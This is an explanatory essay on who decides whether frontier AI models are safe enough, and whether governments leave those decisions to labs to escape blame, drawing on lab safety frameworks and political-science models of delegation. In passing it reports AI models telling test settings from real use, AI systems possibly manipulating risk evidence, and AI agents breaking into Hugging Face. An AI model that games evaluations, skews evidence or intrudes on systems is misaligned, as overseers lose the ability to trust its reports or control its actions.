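# Will governments delegate AI risk decisions to labs in order to escape blame?

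## Who can decide that a frontier AI model is safe enough

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. General-purpose means that one model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out tasks on the web, whereas older AI systems did a single job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, but newer models have since surpassed both. The companies that train frontier models are called developers, or labs. There are few of them, partly because of the expense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risk, puts the cost of building a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

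A model that finds security holes for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. So somebody has to decide how much danger from a model is acceptable, and then whether to release, restrict or withdraw it. Developers have made most of these risk decisions so far, under policies they wrote themselves. One explanation is that this suits governments. If a model helps someone shut down a power grid, an official who declared it safe will look very bad, while one who never ruled on it may not. Officials engage in blame avoidance when they act, before or after a harm, to reduce the blame they will bear. It is hard to tell whether blame avoidance explains who decides about frontier models without first knowing what the decisions are and who could make them.

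### From training to withdrawal

In Bengio and colleagues' account, a developer gathers data, trains a base model on it for weeks or months, refines that model for particular uses, builds it into a product, deploys the product and monitors it. Risk decisions come up throughout this process. Several of those decisions about Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, were made more or less in public.

OpenAI set out what it would count as too dangerous more than a year before it assessed Astra. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A safety framework is a written policy in which a developer sets its thresholds and states what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at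 Critical needs them during development too. At Critical, the 2025 text also committed the company to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company handles smaller harms by other means. Someone at OpenAI chose the figure of "thousands", which no experiment could have supplied. It is a judgment about how much the public should tolerate, and a legislature would have at least as good a claim to make it.

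In some older industries, public bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in American aviation the regulator, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier developers mostly have no such number. They use capability as a stand-in for risk, so their thresholds describe what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to do harm with it, which also depends on who the attackers are and how good the defences are. Nobody has published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds either, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

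A legislature, a minister, an agency or the developer could decide how much risk from a model is acceptable. The developer knows most about what its next model may be able to do. A legislature knows much less and moves slowly; Bengio and colleagues note that major laws take years while the best systems improve from month to month. But facts about the model don't determine how many deaths are tolerable. The developer also lacks facts about some dangers. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a government can know things about it that the lab can't.

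The next step is testing. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest it may have reached a threshold. The company can add slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. Outside auditors or a public agency with enough engineers could choose and run the tests instead, but both depend on what the developer lets them see. Bengio and colleagues write that developers mostly keep to themselves their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. OpenAI's 2025 framework promises third-party testing only if the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced broader access for four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce,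 which would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company under agreed rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This gives the auditors much better information, but doesn't by itself give them a say in whether a model is safe enough.

Even a model's developer can only partly judge whether it is safe enough. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, and Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to distinguish test settings from real use. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

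Someone then has to judge the results, and for OpenAI's Astra model that was OpenAI itself. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come near the threshold. (The breach was a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) The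 rewrite could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them, but the company that set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results also controlled the rewrite.

OpenAI did declare the threshold crossed, which counts in its favour, because a developer has reasons not to. Constantin put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has admitted to the same pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on that company's safety framework, reports that this was one reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy in February 2026. Anthropic said the old version rewarded it for not declaring a threshold reached, since a declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The new version drops the commitment to pause.

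An agency or an auditor could judge the results without that incentive, if it had the evidence. An AI system could too, and this already happens in a small way. When a model stays below the automated score thresholds, OpenAI's internal advisory group may close the matter there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. An AI judge could read far more of the evidence than any committee, but Anthropic says the systems might also be able to manipulate that evidence.

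Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it. Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how developers make decisions on internal use than about public launches. A minister or agency with a veto over public release would therefore act only after some of the danger had begun. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make what the company's policy calls the "ultimate determination". The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already as dangerous. In certain cases an outside reviewer must comment publicly on the company's risk report, but the reviewer can't stop the company from going ahead.

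Restricting a model means choosing who can use it and with what protections, such as limiting access to vetted users, filtering dangerous requests, or releasing it gradually. The developer sees how people use the model and can adjust these restrictions within hours, but a government may know more about who is trying to misuse it.

The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy, and neither the developer nor a government can recall them. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, it can switch the model off, and a government with the legal power could order it to. But by then, applications in health care, finance and education may rely on that model, so switching it off can harm people by breaking many services that had nothing to do with the danger.

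### Blame, accountability and liability

The differences between blame, accountability and liability matter here, though people use the words loosely. Blame is the judgment that someone is responsible for a harm and should face consequences for it. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

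Suppose a country has an AI safety agency that is legally independent of ministers. The agency clears a model called Heron, and at the launch a minister stands beside the developer's chief executive and tells the cameras that Heron is safe. Six months later a gang uses Heron to shut down a chain of hospitals. The law makes the developer pay the hospitals whether or not it was careless, and hardly anyone thinks it was, so it is liable but gets very little blame. The head of the agency spends two days explaining the test results to a parliamentary committee that could dismiss her. The committee finds that she decided reasonably on what she knew, so she has been held accountable but has neither paid nor taken the blame. Voters remember the minister on television, and he loses his seat even though he had no power over the clearance, doesn't have to account for it to the committee and pays the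 hospitals nothing.

Real cases will be less clear-cut. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can work for AI at all, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user all share responsibility.

### Delegating, leaving by default and deferring

Delegation means giving another party the authority to make a decision that one could make oneself. A legislature delegates, for example, when it passes a statute authorizing an agency to set acceptable accident rates. The statute is dated and specifies who now decides, and the legislature can usually take the power back.

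Leaving a decision by default means never claiming it, so that another party makes it. Much of the sequence above fits this description better than it fits delegation. Anthropic's chief executive approves models, but no parliament asked him to. The company says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. Until an outside body takes that role, the company goes on judging its own arguments. Later laws can also build on what companies have already decided. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union, and described its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

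An official can also formally keep the decision but defer to someone else's advice. OpenAI's internal procedure would allow this. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If the leadership accepted every recommendation unread, the advisers would be the real deciders, even though the leadership would still hold that role under the framework. The same is true of a minister who signs whatever the experts recommend. To tell who really decides, one can check how often the person who signs departs from the advice, and whether that person has any independent information on which to do so. A government that relies on a developer's own test results is deferring to the developer on the facts, whoever signs the decision.

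These arrangements can be hard to tell apart from outside. A cabinet that debates an AI safety bill and then drops it has made a deliberate choice without delegating anything. Ten years later, that choice will look the same as never having considered the issue.

### Motive and effect

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether officials leave risk decisions to labs or automated systems because they want to escape blame, and who is accountable if something goes wrong after they have done so.

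Suppose the minister in the Heron story had set up the independent agency purely to avoid blame. He would have failed, since the voters punished him anyway. The share of blame that still falls on whoever delegated a decision is called retained blame, and it may be large. Evidence that officials want to avoid blame by delegating therefore doesn't show that they succeed.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A government might leave testing and release to developers for reasons unrelated to blame. Developers know more about their models, laws take too long, and many governments see a strong AI industry as a strategic asset. Scholars of delegation list other reasons too. After a disaster, it might still turn out that the developer owed nobody an explanation, the agency had no powers and the minister had never been asked. Nobody would be accountable, even if nobody had intended that.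 It would be a mistake to infer a motive from this outcome, even though the people who escaped blame would look as if they had planned it.

The questions of motive and effect also need different evidence and different remedies. Evidence of motive comes from what officials said and did before the harm, including which powers they turned down and whether they gave away unpopular decisions while keeping popular ones. Evidence of effect comes from what happened afterwards, including who testified, who paid and who lost a job. If fear of blame is the cause, giving a ministry more engineers won't make its officials want to take the decision. If the problem is that nobody has to answer for the harm, a legislature can require someone to do so by law without settling why the gap arose. Motive will be hardest to establish where governments left the decision to labs by default, because there may be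 no order, statute or minutes to read.

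## Why officials avoid blame and when they hand decisions to others

Political scientists began studying blame avoidance decades before frontier AI, mostly by looking at welfare cuts and failures in public administration. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, a tendency he called negativity bias.

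Suppose a tax change makes a million people £100 better off and another million £100 worse off. If the losers are twice as likely to change their vote because of it, the government loses votes even though the gains and losses are equal. A politician who understands this will reject some policies that do more good than harm.

Weaver described several strategies politicians use to avoid blame. They limit the agenda to keep awkward questions from coming up for decision. They find scapegoats, leave difficult decisions to others, or switch from an unpopular position to a popular one. They also give up discretion, even when it would have let them claim credit, as when they pass a law that raises benefits automatically with inflation. Legislators who set the increase themselves could take credit for it every year, but they would also take the blame in any year when it was too small. Indexation hands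 the decision to a formula, so the idea of escaping blame through an automatic procedure is much older than AI.

Weaver argued that officials who fail to avoid blame tend to lose their jobs, and then can't pursue any other aim. So even ministers who care only about good policy have a reason to avoid blame, because they have to stay in office to carry that policy out.

But a government with a comfortable lead may push through an unpopular policy without worrying much about blame. Accepting responsibility can also be the better strategy. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found in survey experiments that it did more for an executive's public support after a crisis than shifting the blame.

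### Avoiding blame before and after a harm

Hood's 2011 book *The Blame Game* sorts governments' strategies for avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies, such as excuses and spin, try to change what the public thinks of a harm. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible. Policy strategies change what officials do, usually by steering them towards routines and policies that are unlikely to embarrass anyone, even when a riskier option would work better on average.

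A minister worried about a frontier model can use all three strategies. After a cyberattack, he can say that the attackers would have succeeded without the model (presentation). Before an attack, he can give release decisions to an independent regulator (agency), or he can adopt a fixed checklist and approve every model that passes, so that no official exercises judgment (policy).

Times Higher Education's *The Blame Game* (2011), a review of Hood's book, quotes his admission that nobody had anything close to a systematic test of whether blame-avoidance strategies succeed. Hood also thought that blame can be useful because it can help establish who was responsible. An official who expects to be blamed for a bad approval also has good reason to read the test results before deciding.

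*Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) distinguishes what officials do before a harm from what they do once the public is angry. Anticipatory avoidance aims to keep a potential problem from becoming a public issue and to put the official in a better position if it does. Policy strategies mostly serve the first aim, and agency strategies mostly serve the second. Reactive avoidance relies on presentation, because reassigning responsibility in the week after a disaster is unconvincing. Governments that want to escape blame for a frontier model by leaving the decision to someone else therefore need to arrange this before any harm occurs.

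To avoid blame by handing off a decision, an official has to see the danger coming and have the formal authority to move the decision. Other officials may refuse to take it. The official also gives up the credit if the decision turns out well, which is why Hinterleitner and Sager expect to find more blame-avoiding arrangements in fields where things often go badly wrong than in quiet ones.

One of their examples is parole. Officials who decide whether to release potentially dangerous prisoners early often rely on expert commissions to back them up. These officials defer to the experts but don't delegate the decision, so they still bear the political responsibility. If a released prisoner kills someone, the official can point to the experts' advice but is still the person who approved the release.

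People blame someone only when they perceive a loss and that person seems responsible for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when many organisations are involved. A harm from a frontier model might involve its developer, a company that built an application on it, a hospital that bought the application and a criminal who attacked the hospital. An official could escape blame because so many others were involved, even without having arranged their involvement.

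This makes a motive hard to prove. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that blamed officials can use fragmented structures that already existed as well as ones built for the purpose. Showing that a structure deflects blame therefore doesn't show why it exists. Very successful anticipatory blame avoidance also leaves little to study, because the embarrassing event never reaches the public. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest either comparing fields with different risks of blame, to see whether there is more delegation in the riskier ones, or starting from an existing arrangement and tracing back through the decisions that produced it.

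Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how people can use an ordinary division of labour to shift blame. The company's cars contained software that detected emissions tests and switched on the pollution controls only then. Mitchell, in *Principals, agents, and passing the buck*, recounts how the head of Volkswagen in America told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. A later New York Times investigation found that the engineers had sought approval from top management from the beginning. Mitchell fairly complains that economists usually explain delegation by its efficiency and leave blame out. In this case, though, Volkswagen probably had engineers write the software because that was efficient, not so that it could blame them later.

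### Why legislators create agencies

Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why legislators so often regulate through an agency when they could write a law and let the courts enforce it. Enforcing statutes through the courts had been a normal way to regulate, and many political actors of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did not see agencies as the obvious choice.

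One explanation Fiorina collected is that legislators delegate to escape the burdens of regulating directly, including the political ones. *Democratic Rulemaking* (De Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) describes how the political version of this argument works. Legislators facing a problem with no painless solution pass a law that tells an agency to solve it, and claim credit for acting. When the agency's rules hurt people, those people are angry with the agency.

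Voting for a clean air law, for example, is popular because nearly everyone wants clean air. But someone must then decide which factories have to install expensive filters, and a legislator from a factory town would much rather leave that decision to an agency. She may even be able to help a local factory owner complain to the agency about a rule that her own vote made possible.

Fiorina was careful not to choose one explanation for delegation. The other explanations were a belief that agencies are better at regulating, an ideology that favoured giving power to administrators, and uncertainty about how regulation would turn out. Most of these are compatible with each other. Lack of time must also account for a lot of delegation. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz count more than 2,800 final rules from American agencies in 2013, against 72 public laws from Congress. No legislature could have written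 all those rules, even if its members were willing to take the blame for them.

### Delegation and re-election

The factory town story assumes that voters are angry with the agency and forget who created it. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) instead modeled voters who are not fooled at all, and asked what a self-interested politician would still want to delegate.

There are two public tasks. How well each one turns out for voters depends on the person who performs it:

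y = θ + a

Here y is the outcome, θ is the ability of the person doing the task, and a is the effort they put in. Ability follows a bell curve across people, with average θ̄. Nobody knows their own ability at a task until they have done it. Effort is unpleasant, and each extra unit is more unpleasant than the last. The politician always performs task 1 and can either keep task 2 or give it to an independent bureaucrat.

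The two have different goals. The bureaucrat wants to look competent, for the sake of a later career or a place in history. The politician wants to be re-elected, and otherwise prefers to work as little as possible. (The same mathematics works if the politician is enriching himself at voters' expense. Economists call such gains rents.)

Voters know who performs which task, and hold the politician responsible only for what he has kept. Suppose he has delegated task 2. Voters re-elect him if the outcome of task 1 reaches a threshold, W, which is what they would expect from a challenger. They know nothing about the challenger's ability, so they assume it is average, and they expect any politician in the job to make the same effort, aᵉ. That gives

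W = θ̄ + aᵉ

Voters know the politician's incentives, so in equilibrium they correctly predict how hard he will work, and a equals aᵉ. The condition θ + a ≥ θ̄ + aᵉ then simplifies to θ ≥ θ̄, so he keeps his job if his ability turns out to be at least average, which has a probability of one half.

If he keeps both tasks, voters judge him on the two outcomes together and expect twice as much. Effort cancels out again, so he is re-elected if θ₁ + θ₂ is at least 2θ̄, which still has a probability of one half. Delegation therefore doesn't change his chances of re-election, provided that voters are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome and not about uncertainty.

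Voters never punish the incumbent for delegating a decision he should have kept. They expect the challenger to make the same choice once in office, so replacing him wouldn't get them a better arrangement.

The politician then decides by his own convenience, giving away tasks that take a lot of work and keeping the ones that bring him rents. He is somewhat reluctant to delegate anything, though, because having two tasks lets him put less effort into each. Voters have only one vote and can't punish him for one task separately. In this model, a politician might hand over a tedious and expensive task, such as evaluating frontier models, even if nobody would ever blame him for a mistake.

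Blame comes in with risk. Alesina and Tabellini next suppose that voters are risk-averse, so that they prefer a certain result to a gamble with the same average. They also suppose that one task is safe and the other risky. The safe task works as before. The outcome of the risky one is

y = θ + a + ε

where ε is luck, which averages out to zero and which voters can't see separately.

If the politician keeps the safe task, voters can work out his ability exactly from the result, while the challenger's ability is still unknown. Risk-averse voters will therefore re-elect an incumbent who is slightly below average, so his chances of re-election rise above one half. If he keeps the risky task instead, a bad result might reflect either incompetence or bad luck. Voters are then less sure of his ability, and his advantage shrinks.

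As an illustration (the figures don't come from Alesina and Tabellini), suppose ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that voters have a standard exponential utility function and are cautious enough to treat an unknown challenger as half a point worse than a person known to be average. An incumbent who keeps the safe task then wins about 69 per cent of the time, and one who keeps the risky task wins about 64 per cent. Delegating the risky task therefore helps him, but not by a huge amount.

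Delegating risky tasks also has a drawback for the politician, who has to work harder when luck can't explain a bad result. Alesina and Tabellini therefore conclude that he faces a trade-off between votes and effort, and that risk aversion makes him more willing to delegate risky tasks. They don't prove that he always will, though they state the conclusion more strongly in their abstract.

Alesina and Tabellini explain the result by saying that risk-averse voters punish bad luck more harshly than they reward good luck, so the bureaucrat serves as a kind of scapegoat. They mention central banks as an example. Their algebra supports only the narrower claim that the politician gains because voters learn more about him from a safe task than from a risky one. Luck in their model is as likely to be good as bad, whereas most frontier AI releases cause no catastrophe and a rare one might. The model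 wasn't built for that kind of risk, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a minister would treat a 2 per cent chance of disaster.

The model also assumes that a politician keeps none of the blame for a task he delegates. Alesina and Tabellini say that delegation protects him from blame only if it is complete. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which politicians can always take the credit and pass on the blame. Such politicians would delegate everything, and it isn't clear who would agree to be a bureaucrat. Governments don't delegate everything, so voters must see through at least some of the blame-shifting.

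### Plausible deniability

If voters see through some of this blame-shifting, they could punish officials for delegating. Fox and Jordan (2011), in *Delegation and accountability*, studied a legislator who can set a policy directly or hand it to an expert bureaucrat, and who must consider how voters will view that choice at the next election. They found that, under some conditions, delegating gives the legislator plausible deniability that deciding directly would not.

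Deniability depends mainly on voters lacking information. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz explain that voters may not know whether a legislator delegated for a good reason, such as the agency's expertise, or a bad one, such as corruption. Deniability therefore also depends on honest legislators delegating, because if only shirkers delegated, voters would know that anyone who delegated was shirking.

Officials can most easily deny that they are dodging blame on highly technical subjects such as frontier AI, where delegating is often the right thing to do. An example with invented numbers shows why. A legislature has 70 conscientious members and 30 dodgers, who just want to avoid hard choices. On a very technical question, 60 of the conscientious members delegate because experts will decide better, and so do all 30 dodgers. A voter who sees her representative delegate should think there is a one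 in three chance that he is a dodger. The chance was 30 per cent before he delegated, so she has learned almost nothing about him. On a question that needs no expertise, if only 5 of the conscientious members delegate along with the 30 dodgers, the chance rises to 86 per cent, and she can reasonably vote him out.

Fox and Jordan also found that legal limits on delegation can leave voters better off. Voters lose the benefit of some expertise, but officials who would have delegated to avoid blame have to make the decisions publicly themselves.

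*Plausible deniability* (Strayhorn 2019) models politicians whose agents sometimes misbehave without being asked to. When corruption comes to light, voters can't be certain whether the politician arranged it or an agent acted alone, and in one equilibrium they rationally re-elect him. Politicians who expect this lenience are more likely to delegate the wrongdoing. More transparency can make voters either harsher or more lenient. The paper is about corruption, but an AI model that can do things its developer never intended would seem to offer officials a similar excuse.

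Alesina and Tabellini, like Fox and Jordan, model politicians delegating to a public official rather than a company, which limits how far their results apply to labs. Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat is rewarded only for appearing competent at the assigned task and isn't allowed to switch to a different one. A lab makes money by selling access to its models and can put its best people on whatever it likes. A lab judging whether its own model is safe enough is also the party seeking approval.

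Voters might blame a minister more for trusting a company than for trusting an agency, or they might be so angry with the company that they forget the minister. Delegation to a lab is unlikely to be complete in Alesina and Tabellini's sense, because legislatures can usually pass a law regulating a company later. After a disaster, voters can therefore ask why their legislature didn't pass one.

### When delegation pays

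A small calculation shows how much depends on retained blame. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are not estimates of anything. Imagine an official who cares only about blame. The variables are:

- p, the probability of a disaster
- B, the blame for a disaster that falls on an official who made the decision
- s, the share of that blame which the official retains after delegating
- c, the cost of delegating, including lost credit and any political fight over it

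If the official keeps the decision, the expected blame is pB. If he delegates, he can expect psB, and he also pays c. Delegation pays when the blame he avoids is worth more than the cost:

p(1 − s)B > c

Suppose p is 0.02, B is 100 and c is 0.5. If the official retains 40 per cent of the blame, the left-hand side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2, which is more than 0.5, so he delegates. If he retains 90 per cent, it is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so he keeps the decision. With these numbers, he delegates if he retains less than 75 per cent of the blame.

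The disaster and the public's anger are equally likely in both cases, and only the official's share of the blame differs. Whether avoiding blame is a good reason to delegate therefore depends on how much of it the official keeps after delegating, which several researchers have measured in experiments on people who delegate to others. But an official's motive depends on the share he expects to keep, and he could be badly wrong about it.

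The formula assumes that a disaster is equally likely whoever decides, but a lab might take more risks than the official. If he kept 40 per cent of the blame, he would still prefer to hand over the decision until the lab's probability of disaster reached 3.75 per cent, nearly double his own 2 per cent. He would be protecting himself at the public's expense. If he kept all the blame, he would not accept any increase in risk.

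Leaving a decision to labs by default changes the calculation, because the official doesn't incur c. Claiming the decision is usually harder than leaving it, since it might take a new law, a budget and a dispute with the industry. Even an official who would keep 90 per cent of the blame is then 0.2 better off doing nothing. But inaction is poor evidence that an official wants to avoid blame, because it would spare him the law, the budget and the dispute even if blame didn't exist.

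An official can be blamed for blocking a harmless model as well as for approving a dangerous one. Blocking a harmless model is harder to recognize as a mistake, because nobody sees how the model would have performed in use. But a company abroad might release a very similar model without trouble, and the official would then have to explain why local hospitals and businesses went without it.

Suppose an official who keeps the decision has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a harmless model, and would get 10 units of blame for doing so. That adds 1 to his expected blame. A lab is unlikely to block its own harmless model, so he avoids nearly all of this blame by leaving the decision to the lab. Even if he would still get 90 per cent of the blame for a disaster, delegating to the lab now reduces his expected blame by about 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, which is again more than the 0.5 he loses by delegating. An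 independent agency would help him less, because it might also block harmless models and he might get part of the blame.

An official who makes the decision himself can reduce the risk of disaster by blocking more models, but this also makes him more likely to block harmless ones. His choice will depend on which mistake people notice, and the public notices sudden losses to identifiable people much more than small benefits that never arrived. An official afraid of blame might therefore try to avoid it by being very strict rather than by leaving everything to the labs. Strictness may be more tempting than delegation after a frightening incident, since people will ask why the government still isn't acting.

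### Other reasons to hand over a decision

Anyone who wants to show that governments are dodging blame has to address several other explanations, most of them plausible. Each would lead governments to act differently in at least some ways.

Lack of expertise is the most obvious other reason to delegate. A legislature that doesn't understand a model's test results has a good reason to let someone else interpret them. But an official who delegated only for this reason would hand over the technical work and still decide how many deaths are tolerable. She would also take on more of the work as her ministry hired better engineers. If she has excellent engineers and still refuses to make the final decision, lack of expertise isn't the reason.

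Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models how an agency can be useful because it keeps political leaders from receiving or acting on some information. The information comes from an outside party, such as a regulated company, and an agency with the right policy preferences can get that party to produce better information than the leader could. An official who seems to be avoiding the evidence may therefore be part of a sensible arrangement that protects her from the industry. One can distinguish this from blame avoidance by checking whether the agency gets better evidence and uses it, since an official who only wants distance from the decision would have no reason to care.

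Officials may also hand over decisions to save money and scarce staff, since testing frontier models takes both. Alesina and Tabellini's risk-neutral case shows that politicians will give away laborious tasks without any thought of blame. A government could charge developers a fee that covers the whole cost of assessment. If officials accept the money for testing but still don't want the power to say no, they were not just saving money.

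Lobbying is harder to distinguish from fear of blame, because it can produce nearly the same laws. Labs may prefer to judge their own models and may persuade legislators to let them. Alesina and Tabellini argue that when several industries are competing to influence a politician, he will want to keep the decision because he can get campaign contributions out of it. If a single powerful lobby has all the bargaining power, he gains little by keeping the decision and is willing to give it to an independent bureaucrat.

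The best way to tell whether officials delegate decisions to labs because of lobbying or fear of blame is to see how they react to a proposal for a strict independent regulator. Officials who fear blame should support it, because the regulator would make the dangerous decisions and take the criticism, while officials acting for the industry should oppose it. If officials resist a strict regulator but are happy with a weak one, lobbying is the better explanation.

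International competition may also lead a government to leave decisions to labs, if it believes that slowing its own labs would give another country an advantage. Such a government should be willing to decide for itself under an agreement that bound its rivals to similar rules. It should also worry less about slowing its labs when they are far ahead, and become more permissive when they fall behind. An official who fears blame would find the decision just as unpleasant in all these situations, though a treaty might let governments share the blame.

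Some officials dislike regulation on principle. They can be expected to leave companies alone in low-risk and dangerous fields alike, and to say so proudly. An official trying to avoid blame would be more selective and much quieter, since boasting about leaving companies alone ties the official to whatever they do next. A politician's record in other fields can help distinguish the two motives. Someone who readily regulates food labels and tractors but wants nothing to do with frontier AI doesn't have a general objection to rules.

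Finally, the law may not let an official decide. A minister might have no power to stop a release, or a constitution might reserve the matter to another level of government. One can test this explanation by checking whether officials use the powers they have and ask for more. If a minister says she has no authority but has not used a statute that gives it to her, the legal explanation is weak. If she keeps asking the legislature for the power and it keeps refusing, it makes more sense to examine the legislature's motives than hers.

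De Figueiredo and Stiglitz mention that a governing majority might also delegate to protect its policy from the next majority. This should be most common when the majority expects to lose power, and it should produce arrangements that are hard to undo. Leaving decisions to labs by default doesn't fit this motive well, since the next government could end it with an ordinary law.

Several of these explanations may be true at once, as Fiorina said of the ones he collected. A legislator can lack expertise, find the labs' arguments about foreign competition appealing, and also be relieved not to decide. The useful question is whether fear of blame explains anything the other reasons don't.

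### Five predictions

If officials try to escape blame by leaving risk decisions to labs or automated systems, and this works, the following should be true.

1. **People blame an official less for a harm when someone else made the decision.** Retained blame should be well below 100 per cent, and officials should expect it to be. It may differ between a public agency, a company and a machine. If officials retain nearly all the blame, delegation doesn't protect them, although they might still try it by mistake.

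2. **Officials give away the decisions that attract blame and keep the ones that bring credit.** This should hold within a single field, where expertise and cost are similar. An official might announce a new AI research centre personally while leaving to others the question of which models are too dangerous. If officials give away popular and unpopular decisions at the same rate, some other reason is probably at work.

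3. **Officials decline the final decision even when they could make it.** The best cases are those in which a government has the engineers, the money and the legal power to judge a model but still leaves the judgment to its developer. If governments start deciding as soon as they are able to, then lack of expertise, money or authority was the real obstacle.

4. **Officials step in when doing nothing becomes the more embarrassing choice.** Their interventions should follow public scares and press coverage more closely than they follow technical evidence about danger. A government that acts on a worrying test result before the public has heard of it counts against this prediction.

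5. **After a failure, officials point to whoever held the decision, and this costs them less than it would have cost to decide.** They should say that the lab, the agency or the system was responsible, and should suffer fewer resignations, hostile inquiries or lost votes than officials who made similar mistakes themselves. This prediction is about the effect of handing a decision over, not the motive.

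## Experiments on blame when people delegate to other people or organisations

The first prediction is that people blame an official less when someone else made the decision. Researchers can test this by keeping the harm the same and changing only who made the decision. Economists have done this with small sums of money, and political scientists with questionnaires about invented governments. Most of these experiments found that delegating lowers blame, but estimates of how much blame the delegator keeps range from about a quarter to nearly all of it.

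### A game with a delegate

The economists' experiments build on the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) divides some money with others who have no say. Researchers can add punishment by letting the people who lose out pay to take money away from the other players. The amount they take measures blame. It has one advantage over a questionnaire rating, because players have to spend real money to blame someone.

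Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, also let the dictator pass the choice to someone else. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A, the dictator, had 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. A could divide them equally, so that everyone got 5, or unfairly, so that A and B got 9 each and the two receivers got 1 each. A could instead pass this choice to B, who couldn't refuse it. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to remove up to 7 points in total from the other players.

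The main version had 144 participants. When A chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. A's punishment was therefore about 31 per cent of what it was when A chose the unfair split directly. The total taken from the two players hardly changed (5.02 points without delegation and 5.27 with it), so delegation moved most of the punishment from A to B.

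Bartling and Fischbacher also tested the motive by running the same game without punishment. Only 17 per cent of dictators delegated in that version, against 56 per cent when receivers could punish. B had no more expertise or time than A, so the usual reasons for delegating were absent. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

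Delegation still shifted blame when Bartling and Fischbacher had another 96 people play ten times. The dictators retained even less of the punishment, about 25 per cent, and they delegated more often, in 53 per cent of cases in the first five rounds and 66 per cent in the last five. But the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so receivers couldn't follow a particular dictator's behaviour over time, as voters can with a minister.

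To explain who got punished, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a formula. It holds each player responsible for a bad outcome according to how much that player's action raised its probability. Let α be the share of dictators who choose the unfair split themselves, δ the share who delegate, and β the share of delegates who then choose the unfair split. Before anyone acts, the probability of an unfair split is α + δβ. Delegating changes it to β, and the delegate's unfair choice raises it to 1. The dictator's share of the responsibility is therefore

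(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

In the main version, 6 of the 36 dictators chose the unfair split and 20 delegated, and 8 of those 20 delegates chose unfairly. The probability of an unfair split was therefore 0.39 before anyone acted and 0.40 once a dictator had delegated. For a receiver who knew these frequencies, the formula would assign a dictator who delegated about 2 per cent of the responsibility. These dictators actually received about 25 per cent of the two players' combined punishment, presumably because they could have chosen the fair split and hadn't. The formula still predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. It implies that a minister should get very little blame for leaving a release decision to a developer with a reputation for care, and much more for leaving it to a reckless one.

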